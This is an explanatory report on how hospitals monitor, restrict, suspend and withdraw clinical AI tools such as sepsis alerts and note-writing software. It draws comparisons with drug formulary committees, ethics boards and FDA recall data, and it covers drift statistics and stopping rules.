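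Suppose a hospital's laboratory changes the units in which it reports lactate, a blood test that helps doctors judge how serious an infection is, and the sepsis alert starts treating normal results as dangerous. An automatic check on the incoming data could catch this the next morning, while an audit would not catch it until the next scheduled review. Passive reporting would catch it only if a nurse suspected the software and found time to fill in a form. But a nurse might also report that the alerts go to a phone nobody carries at night, which a check on the data would not detect.

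### Why most harm goes unreported

Most harmful reactions to drugs are never reported. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%, or about six reports for every 100 reactions. Serious reactions can be reported just as rarely. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is an often fatal drug reaction in which large areas of skin blister and peel away. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. But a study at one Australian centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

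A count of reports therefore can't show how often a drug harms people, and a rise in the count may only mean that staff have become more diligent about reporting. If a hospital went from reporting 6% of reactions to reporting 12%, its reports would double even if patients had no more reactions than before.

Passive reporting is still useful for drugs because some reactions are so unusual that one or two cases raise suspicion. A failed sepsis alert rarely stands out like that, because patients also die of sepsis in hospitals that have no alert. A doctor whose patient got antibiotics too late may never learn that the software should have issued a warning.

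Staff often fail to report problems with medical devices too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools surveys of health professionals. On average, 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys. Health care facilities supply about 0.5% of the reports in the FDA's device database and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. Nearly all the rest come from manufacturers.

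Manufacturers' reports also have gaps. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of reports in which companies summarise events instead of describing each one. In 57% of these reports, companies identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, they wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 others. The study covered medical devices generally, not just those with AI.

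### AI in the FDA's device reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies bacteria and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may report more diligently, and the database doesn't show how often people use each device, so the high counts don't establish that these products are dangerous.

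None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had made the report. All three gaps were larger than for medical devices in general. The reporting categories (malfunction, injury and death) also suit hardware better than models. A model that has become less accurate for older patients still produces a score every time, and no single score proves that anything is wrong.

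Other researchers have tried to find out how often AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 108 of 429 reports (25%) were possibly related to AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events, of which 82% involved problems in getting data to the AI and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up a larger share of the events that harmed patients than of all events. A hospital that tests only the model would miss most such problems.

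A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), shows how hard the reports are to interpret. A navigation system for sinus surgery had eight reports of malfunctions or injury in roughly its first three years on the market. After its maker added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 more. The reports don't establish what caused any of these events or show how many operations used the system. The system's current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. A hospital that uses such a system can count its own operations, so it could compare complication rates before and after the change.

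A lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe, either. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found no FDA report or European safety notice for 826 of 903 AI devices. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, accounting for about half of all the recalls in the study.

The FDA also has fewer people to look for problems. Reuters reported that one unit lost about 15 of its roughly 40 AI scientists in 2025. Their work included testing whether devices' performance deteriorated over time. The reporting system does not cover tools that are not legally devices, which may include most note-writing tools.

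Hospitals could make reporting easier for staff by putting a button beside the alert that automatically records the time, ward, software version and score. This would fill many of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found. The AI committee also needs to see ordinary incident reports, because a nurse may file a missed alert under "delayed treatment" without mentioning software. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend formal links between the formulary committee and the hospital's patient safety committee, and an AI committee needs such links at least as much.

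### What audits of drug use find

A medication-use evaluation checks how staff use a drug, even if no one has complained. No hospital can do this for every drug, so *Guidelines on Medication-Use Evaluation* (2021) lists characteristics that help a committee decide which drugs to evaluate first.

*Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* describes an eight-month audit at a large academic hospital. Doctors there could start a restricted drug provisionally, before an infectious disease specialist had ordered it. Of the 43 orders that stayed provisional, 72% met the hospital's criteria, compared with 97% to 100% of the orders that involved a specialist. The auditors found no sign that infections had worsened as a result, so passive reporting would probably have missed the orders that fell short of the criteria.

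Auditors can help current patients only if they work quickly. *Effect of drug utilization reviews on the quality of in-hospital prescribing* describes one hospital where a pharmacist checked the day's prescriptions for the stomach drug cisapride every evening for three months and contacted the doctor about any that didn't meet the criteria. The pharmacy sent staff a newsletter with the overall results six months after the checks ended, which might have improved later prescribing but was too late to help the patients in the audit.

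Some hospitals check every order. A Chinese hospital described in *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* found problems with 2.33% of about 709,000 orders for intravenous drugs in three months of 2019. A year later, with new checking software, it found problems with 1.66% of about 688,000 orders. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

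Continuous figures can also be ambiguous. In a South Korean programme that approves restricted antibiotics, requests rose from 546 to 749 a month while the rejection rate fell from 3.8% to 2.6%. *Sustainability and Impact of an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program on Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Consumption* suggests that doctors had learned the criteria. But both rates work out at about 20 rejections a month, so perhaps the reviewers only had time to challenge that many. An AI committee would face the same uncertainty if nurses began to dismiss fewer alerts, because the alerts might have improved or the nurses might have stopped thinking about them.

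### Yearly reviews and data monitoring committees

In continuing review, an IRB periodically audits a study using evidence supplied mostly by the investigator. The board usually receives a progress report on how many people have joined or left the study, any harm they have suffered, and any changes to the plan. For a survey or a study of stored blood samples, there is seldom much to report.

When federal agencies revised the Common Rule, they dropped the requirement for continuing review of most research that qualifies for expedited review, and of studies with only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left. They thought these reviews took time without adding much protection. Institutions had to follow the new rule from January 2019. A board can still require continuing review if it records why, and investigators must still report unexpected problems and ask before changing the study.

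An AI committee could likewise skip the yearly paperwork for a low-risk tool, as long as incidents and software updates still trigger a review. But unlike a survey, which usually stays as safe as it was unless someone changes it, a model can get worse on its own, so even a low-risk tool needs an automatic check on its data.

For riskier trials, sponsors often appoint a data monitoring committee, an independent group of clinicians and statisticians who see the accumulating results for each treatment and can recommend stopping the trial. In the 1980s, for example, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, assuming they prevented deaths. In 1989 the monitors of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that 56 of 730 patients taking one of two such drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. A doctor with a few such patients could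 not have noticed the difference, because people often die after heart attacks anyway.

Early looks can also mislead, as one did in the aducanumab trial that stopped early and later showed a small benefit.

An AI committee can make its monitoring independent by having someone with no stake in the tool examine the tool's results. The committee usually has no comparison group, because once a hospital switches an alert on everywhere, no similar patients are left without it. A staged rollout would preserve a comparison group for a few months.

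### What to measure in an AI tool

Many American hospitals check only some of their models after launch, and Conteh and colleagues found that hospitals underused continuous surveillance and failed to check for bias in subgroups. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could track the following:

| What to measure | Example | When the result is known | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with no recent lactate result | Same day | A new routine for ordering tests |
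| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | Same day | Sicker patients in winter |
| Clinician response | Minutes from the alert to a nurse's visit | Within days | Staff shortages |
| Performance | Share of alerts followed by sepsis | Days or weeks | A lower sepsis rate, or successful treatment |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths among all patients on the ward | Months | Any other change in care |

Each measure also needs checking separately for subgroups, such as older patients or those who need an interpreter, because an average over all patients can hide a fault that affects one group. Conteh and colleagues cite a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, so too few of them qualified for extra care.

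The measures in the upper rows are quicker to collect but less important. If the number of alerts doubles overnight, the hospital knows at once that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off. Deaths matter most, but they are the slowest to count and the hardest to connect to the alert.

### How much models drift

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The study measured AUROC and the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means that the predicted differences in risk between patients match the real ones. If the slope is below 1, the model exaggerates those differences.

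| What the system predicts | AUROC before launch | AUROC in months 1–6 | AUROC later | Slope before launch | Slope in months 1–6 | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

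In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUROC barely moved, but its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. A committee that watched only the AUROC would have seen little wrong, even though a fixed alert threshold no longer corresponded to the same risk.

Calibration was worse in all four systems when more of the model's inputs were missing. In the two hospital-ward models, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. Changes in patients' demographics had little to do with the worse calibration. This helps committees because a computer can count missing inputs immediately, whereas outcomes took up to two weeks to confirm for sepsis and up to eight weeks for the clinic diagnoses.

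The study covers only four systems in one organisation, and it can't show that filling in the missing data would have restored calibration. Also, not every model decays quickly. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models from Hong Kong's public hospitals on patients from 2018. A model trained only on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. But these tests used past records and measured how well the models ranked patients, so they don't show whether the predicted risks stayed accurate.

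*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested on data from the following six years. Its average AUROC was slightly higher than in training (0.875 against 0.860), but its average daily error in the number of beds needed, which staff would rely on, rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months was no better. Each retraining also creates a new version for the committee to check, so more frequent updates aren't automatically safer.

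### When an alert prevents what it predicted

Some of the decline in Kopanitsa's first two models could have come from staff acting on the scores. For example, an alert might flag 100 patients, 20 of whom would need intensive care within a day if nobody intervened. If nurses respond quickly and eight of the 20 recover on the ward, the records will contain only 12 transfers, and the alert's positive predictive value will appear to be 12% instead of 20%.

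A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like the eight who recovered are at low risk, when in fact they recovered because someone helped them. It might then stop flagging such patients.

Bias can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. As in the earlier sepsis example, the alert may prompt tests that lead to extra diagnoses. Collecting more of the same data won't correct either bias.

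A hospital could withhold a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients. This would give the clearest answer, but it is hard to justify for patients with very high scores, and it may be research that needs IRB approval. Without withholding any alerts, the hospital could instead compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are nearly alike except that only one group triggers an alert, but the comparison shows nothing about patients with much higher scores.

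The nurse who answers an alert could also record whether the patient looked unwell at that moment. That judgment is subjective, and knowing about the alert may influence it, but later treatment can't change it. Recording how staff responded helps too. If positive predictive value falls while nurses are responding faster and fewer patients are dying, the committee should hesitate before concluding that the model has got worse.

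### How many alerts a hospital must check

Even without these biases, small hospitals and small subgroups produce too few alerts to reveal a modest decline quickly. Suppose 20% of a sepsis alert's warnings were correct at approval, and the committee wants to know if this falls to 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of alerts it must check is:

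[1.645 × √(0.20 × 0.80) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 368

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each level of accuracy.

At 40 alerts a month, the hospital would need about nine months to get an answer. For a subgroup with six alerts a month, it would need about five years. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after about four years, so the hospital might be using different software before it had an answer for that subgroup.

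The calculation is also optimistic because it treats the original 20% as exact. If that figure comes from a sample, the hospital needs about 710 alerts from before the change and about 710 from after it. Repeated alerts for one patient don't count as separate evidence.

Larger falls are much easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% requires only about 83 alerts, which take two months to collect across the whole hospital and 14 months in the subgroup. For small groups, a committee might reasonably aim to use its own data to detect only large failures.

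A real fall in positive predictive value may not mean the model has become worse. If the sepsis rate in the hypothetical ward described earlier dropped from 6% to about 4.3%, perhaps because of better infection control, positive predictive value would fall from 20% to 15% with no change in the model. Nurses would get more false alarms for each true one, so the committee might want to raise the alert threshold, but it would have no reason to replace the model.

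### Checking often without constant false alarms

A hospital may prefer to test every month rather than wait nine months for one test. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With separate monthly tests for five subgroups, the chance rises to 95%. Each monthly test would also include only 40 alerts, so it would detect the fall from 20% to 15% only about one time in eight.

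One remedy is a control chart, which plots a measurement over time between limits that chance alone should rarely cross. The limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. With 40 alerts a month and an average positive predictive value of 20%, the limits would be about 1% and 39%, so only a month with no correct alerts would cross the lower one. This chart would produce almost no false alarms, but it would almost certainly miss a fall to 15%. Control charts work better for detecting sudden faults in things the hospital can count in large numbers, such as missing laboratory results.

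A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at detecting slow declines because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. In a simple version, the score starts at zero, rises by one for each false alert and falls by five for each correct one, but never drops below zero. Someone investigates when it reaches 50. The score tends to drift back towards zero if 20% of alerts are correct, and to climb if only 15% are. With 40 checked alerts a month, the chart would take about seven and a half months on average to signal a fall to 15%, and would give a false alarm about once every six and a half years if the rate stayed at 20%.

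Testing the data five times, each at the 5% level, would give about a 14% chance of a false alarm. Data monitoring committees use sequential tests, which set a stricter threshold for early looks to keep the overall risk at the chosen level. With five looks, the commonly used O'Brien-Fleming method requires a p-value of about 0.000005 at the first look and about 0.04 at the last. This method suits a pilot with a fixed end date, while a CUSUM can run for as long as the tool is in use.

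Neither method establishes how large a decline should worry a committee. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists this among the open research questions, along with how to check calibration and subgroups when outcomes are late or scarce. For now, a committee has to choose its own limits, preferably before it sees any results.

### Monitoring note-writing tools

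A note-writing tool produces no score to plot, and there is no settled way to monitor it. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to monitor generative devices once they are in use. Hospitals can measure how much doctors edit the drafts, but if doctors sign more of them unchanged, the drafts could be getting better or the doctors could be reading them less carefully.

Reading the notes alone can reveal contradictions but not most omissions, so someone has to compare a sample of notes with the recordings. The hospital needs to arrange for the vendor to keep some recordings long enough for this check, with patients' permission.

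Finding no serious errors in a small sample does not show that they are rare. If reviewers check 100 random notes and find none, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month, a 3% rate would mean 300 notes with serious errors each month. To lower the upper limit to 1%, reviewers would need to check about 300 notes and find no serious errors, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per note.

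Another language model could do the first check. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 notes contain a serious error, and the checking model catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the good notes. Clinicians would read 650 flagged notes and find 160 of the errors. That is far more efficient than reading notes at random, but the checking model would miss 40 bad notes. The hospital would still need to read some unflagged notes, especially if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

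The hospital can also rerun its fixed set of test consultations after every update to detect changes in the software. Random samples of real notes can reveal changes in how people use it, such as doctors starting to use it for consultations in another language.

### Who does the work

Published costs for this kind of monitoring are scarce, but a hospital can estimate its own. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to decide whether an alert was correct, checking 40 alerts a month takes ten hours. That is manageable for one tool, but Duke's programme was managing 52 models in 2022, and ten hours a month for each would occupy more than three full-time staff. This is a good reason to follow the American Heart Association in matching the effort to the risk, with automatic data checks for every tool and manual checks for those that could seriously hurt someone.

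Sharing results would help most with small subgroups. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a new registry from the American College of Radiology that aims to collect performance data on AI tools in use. The paper also reports that most regulators' databases do not mark which devices use AI, so hospitals can't easily get this information from regulators.

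If ten hospitals each had six alerts a month for the subgroup in the earlier example, together they could collect 368 alerts in about six months instead of five years. They would have to use the same version and threshold, agree on what counts as sepsis, and compare their separate results before combining them.

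## Restricting, suspending and withdrawing a tool

Monitoring protects patients only if someone acts on the results. Suppose ten hospitals pool their figures and find that a sepsis alert has become unreliable for patients over 80. Each hospital can restrict the alert by narrowing who uses it, where, or for which patients, perhaps by switching it off for that age group. It can also suspend the alert, stopping its use while staff investigate, or withdraw it, ending its permitted use. The vendor may also issue a recall, which means taking a faulty product back from customers or correcting it where it is. For software, a recall is often just an update.

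Different people can order each step:

| Action | Drug | Research study | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Formulary committee | IRB, by requiring changes to the study | AI committee, if the hospital can change the settings |
| Suspension | Formulary committee, or the pharmacy in an emergency | IRB, sponsor or federal agency | Whoever the hospital's policy names, if it names anyone |
| Withdrawal | Formulary committee, sometimes with senior doctors' approval | IRB, sponsor or federal agency | AI committee or an executive |
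| Recall | Usually the manufacturer | Does not apply | Usually the manufacturer; the FDA can order one for a dangerous device |

At a hospital described in American Health & Drug Benefits, the formulary committee can recommend putting a drug on a "do not dispense" list, but a medical board can change or reject the recommendation. AI committees have the least settled procedures. The charter of Michigan's AI committee, for example, has no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement.

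### How often committees remove drugs

Drug lists tend to grow. The VA's national formulary had about 1,100 drugs in December 1999. In the formulary's first two and a half years, the VA added 26 drugs and deleted six, according to GAO's *VA Health Care* (1999). The VA generally waited until a drug had been on the market for a year before listing it, which may have prevented some deletions. The World Health Organization added 2.6 medicines to its model list of essential medicines for every one it removed between 1979 and 2017, according to *Essential medicines concept and health technology assessment approaches to prioritising medicines*. Comparable figures for individual American hospitals are hard to find.

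A review of a whole formulary can remove more items than it adds. Matlala and colleagues report that one provincial review in Gauteng removed 71 items and added 46. But such reviews can be rare. Burke, Bowen and colleagues surveyed ten hospital organisations in 2011 for *Management of Hospital Formularies in Ontario* (2016) and found that four had not done a major formulary review in the previous ten years.

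The Gauteng committees removed drugs for safety reasons, but also because doctors had stopped prescribing them, the national list had changed, supplies had run short or the price was too high. In one safety case, a district committee argued that primary care clinics could not monitor patients closely enough to use injectable phenytoin, an anti-seizure drug, and should leave it to hospitals. The South African insurers that Perumal-Pillay and Suleman interviewed might drop a brand-name drug once cheaper generics made it too expensive by comparison.

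An AI committee that withdraws tools only when they cause harm will keep many that the hospital doesn't need. An alert that nurses ignore still has to be maintained, and it makes them more likely to ignore other alerts.

Restrictions are much more common than removals. At UC San Diego, 377 of 1,435 medications (26%) had free-text notes on their formulary status, most of them restrictions, according to *Formulary Reconciliation*. Staff had worded these notes in 309 different ways, which a clean-up reduced to 155 under six headings. An AI committee could avoid this clean-up by agreeing on a few standard restrictions at the start.

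When a Spanish hospital removed two heparins, a type of blood thinner, from its formulary, their use fell immediately by 67% and 73%, according to *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines*. Some use continued, so a committee should check whether a product is still being used after removing it.

### A sepsis drug that hospitals restricted

In November 2001 the FDA approved drotrecogin alfa (Xigris), Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis. In the main trial, with 1,690 patients, 24.7% of those on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 30.8% of those on placebo. Serious bleeding was more common with the drug (3.5% against 2.0%). The FDA's outside advisers had split 10 to 10 on whether to approve it, and the agency limited its approval to adults at high risk of death.

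A course of the drug cost nearly $7,000. Many hospitals allowed only critical-care specialists to order it, and only for patients who met written criteria for severity of illness and risk of bleeding.

Later trials found no benefit. One trial in patients at lower risk of death was stopped early. In another trial, in patients with septic shock, 26.4% of those given the drug died, compared with 24.2% of those given a placebo. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide in October 2011, almost ten years after its approval.

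The restrictions spared some patients a risk of bleeding from a drug that wouldn't have helped them. But they left open whether the drug helped the patients who still received it, and no single hospital had enough patients to find out. An AI committee that restricts a tool because it doubts the tool works should therefore record what evidence would resolve the doubt, who is collecting it, and when the committee will decide again, because the restriction may otherwise remain for the life of the product.

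### When an ethics board or regulator stops research

The Common Rule lets an IRB suspend or end its approval if investigators do not follow the board's requirements, or if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm. The board must give its reasons and promptly tell the investigator, the institution's officials and the federal agency. It can act without proving that the study caused the harm, which would often take too long.

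In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how the lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug that the FDA had not approved for inhalation. Her lungs failed, and she died about a month later.

Roche was the third volunteer to inhale hexamethonium. The first had developed a cough and shortness of breath, but the investigator did not report this to the IRB at the time. The IRB had approved the study without obtaining enough evidence that the inhaled drug was safe. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but the investigator's literature search had missed them, and the consent form did not mention the danger.

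In July 2001 the federal Office for Human Research Protections suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins, which had about 2,400 studies. Participants could continue in a study if stopping would harm them. The office had found wider failings at Hopkins. For example, the review board did not discuss most new studies individually at its full meetings. The office lifted the suspension within days, after Hopkins submitted a plan to correct the problems, but many studies needed another review. Hopkins also added review boards and tightened its requirements for literature searches.

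If the first volunteer's cough had been reported, the study might have been stopped before Roche took part. An AI committee likewise needs to hear about problems that have not yet seriously hurt anyone. The exception for existing participants is also worth copying. If a hospital suspends a sepsis alert at noon, a nurse should still visit the patients it flagged that morning.

### Hospitals that have switched AI off

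The best-documented case of a hospital switching off an AI tool is the University of Michigan's. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses had said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter co-written by the committee's chair. The letter explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model was being used on patients unlike those it was trained on.

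Neither account gives the date of the nurses' first complaint, so it isn't clear how quickly the committee responded. The 2021 study does show how the number of alerts changed at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's:

| Days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 15 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
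| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them had alerts. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been as accurate as before. But by the fourth week there were 43% more alerts than before the pandemic, and nurses were already under strain. That can be reason enough to suspend an alert, even if nobody has shown that the model got worse.

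More recent cases are less well documented and mostly involve administrative tools. In *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review), executives explain why they dropped theirs. Baptist Health South Florida retired a tool meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who had better options. City of Hope, a cancer centre in California, replaced a commercial documentation tool with its own because of concerns about security and privacy. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was much harder to install than the health system had been told.

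The executives do not say whether a committee made these decisions or how long the problems had lasted. Hospitals are also more likely to talk to a trade magazine about a chatbot that few people used than about a clinical model that harmed someone.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

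Ren and colleagues used a slightly different list of 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer and other differences.

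A hospital that buys a new AI device should therefore plan its first full review within a year and ask the vendor for a clinical study. But it can't assume that a device without a recall works well. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Software may cause fewer problems, or its makers may fix faults through ordinary updates without labelling them as recalls, and neither study would count those updates. Device recalls also don't cover tools that aren't legally devices.

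### Why it is hard to switch a tool off

Tarabichi, who works on AI at MetroHealth, told HealthLeaders that hospitals are much better at launching tools than at retiring them. Retiring a tool is hard partly because it becomes part of the record software. For example, a sepsis alert may also add the patient to a nurse's task list and open a set of suggested orders. If the IT department switches off only the warning, nurses may assume that an empty task list means nobody is at risk.

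Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend preparing a substitute workflow before launch so that care can continue if a tool goes offline. They also want hospitals to name the people responsible for each tool, which they say often doesn't happen. At Duke, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Hospitals need to reassign these roles when people leave, or a tool can remain in use after everyone who knew why the hospital bought it has left. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls such a gap in responsibility an "accountability vacuum".

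Contracts can make the problem worse. A hospital that has paid for a five-year licence may be reluctant to switch off a bad tool in the second year because doing so seems to waste three years' fees, even though keeping the tool running won't recover that money. The hospital should negotiate the right to suspend a tool without penalty, and to leave the contract if the tool fails a test both sides have agreed on.

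A hospital may also keep a tool running in the hope that it will improve. John Muir Health in California told Becker's Hospital Review that it had kept some disappointing AI pilots because the vendors were continually improving them. That may be the right choice, but a vendor can always promise a better version, so the hospital should decide in advance how long it will wait.

### What happens to clinicians' skills

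Clinicians may also have become worse at working without the tool. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of its quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

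Something other than lost skill may, however, explain the fall in detection rates. The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed, and detection rates may vary with the season or have already been falling. The centres were still using AI for other examinations, so the study measured how doctors performed without AI while it remained part of their routine, not after a hospital had removed it for good.

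A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing removal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
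|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After both groups lost it, neither did significantly better or worse than at the start. But the trial was too small to rule out a harmful effect. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. AI had not raised the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

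The two studies do not settle whether using AI weakens doctors' skills, and neither tested sepsis alerts. A nurse who has relied on an alert for three years may have stopped checking every patient for early signs of infection, or may never have learned to. A hospital can find out by hiding the alert from one ward's nurses for a day while a separate team watches its output. This drill also tests the substitute workflow before an emergency.

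### Writing a stopping rule at approval

Many of these difficulties are easier to handle before launch, when nobody yet depends on the tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team proposing a tool define its safety thresholds and plan how to pause or disable it. The table below shows a hypothetical stopping rule for a sepsis alert at a large hospital. The alert usually flags about 40 patients a day, and staff check a random sample of 40 alerts a month for accuracy.

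| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The current version, at its approved threshold, on adult wards only |
| Owners | The head of the rapid response nurses and a named IT analyst, each with a deputy |
| Suspend immediately | Laboratory results have not reached the model for four hours, or the alert may have contributed to a death or serious injury |
| Who can suspend it | Either owner or the senior nurse on duty, without asking the committee |
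| Decide within one working day | The share of patients flagged has been 1.5 times its usual level for two days; the owners suspend the alert or record why they haven't |
| Restrict | The alert catches fewer than half of at least 50 sepsis cases in an important group, such as patients over 70 |
| Withdraw | The monthly checks signal a fall in accuracy, and the vendor or hospital can't correct it within three months |
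| Substitute | Nurses screen every patient by hand once a shift, starting the same day |
| Restart | The committee votes after a two-week silent trial; after a false alarm, both owners can restart the alert together |
| Expiry | Twelve months after approval |

The alert is deliberately easier to stop than to restart. A single nurse can switch it off at any hour, but restarting it after a real fault requires a committee vote. The nurse will sometimes be wrong, and patients will then lose a useful alert for a few hours. That seems acceptable if the hospital has a tested substitute, but much less so if it doesn't.

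The figures from the 24 hospitals suggest why the rule uses the share of patients flagged instead of the total number of alerts. The share passed 1.5 times its usual level in the third week of the pandemic, before Michigan paused its alerts. A trigger set at double the usual share would not have fired until the fourth week. A trigger set at double the usual number of alerts would not have fired at all in those six weeks, because the hospitals had far fewer patients. A single hospital's figures vary more from day to day, so each hospital should test any trigger on its own past data to see how many false alarms the trigger would have caused.

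### Whether approvals should expire

If a tool's approval has an expiry date, its supporters must show that it should stay in use. This matters because a busy clinician has little reason to argue for removing it. Four of the ten Ontario committees gave some drugs probationary approval and reviewed them again after three, six or twelve months. Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators do something similar, letting a device's clearance lapse unless its manufacturer supplies confirming data.

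Intermountain Health, a health system based in Utah, takes nearly the opposite approach with drugs. Once its formulary committee has decided on a drug, it will not reconsider the decision for two years unless the drug's safety or efficacy changes significantly. This stops requesters from asking again every time they are turned down. The rule suits drugs better than AI, because a drug's molecule stays the same while a vendor can change a model.

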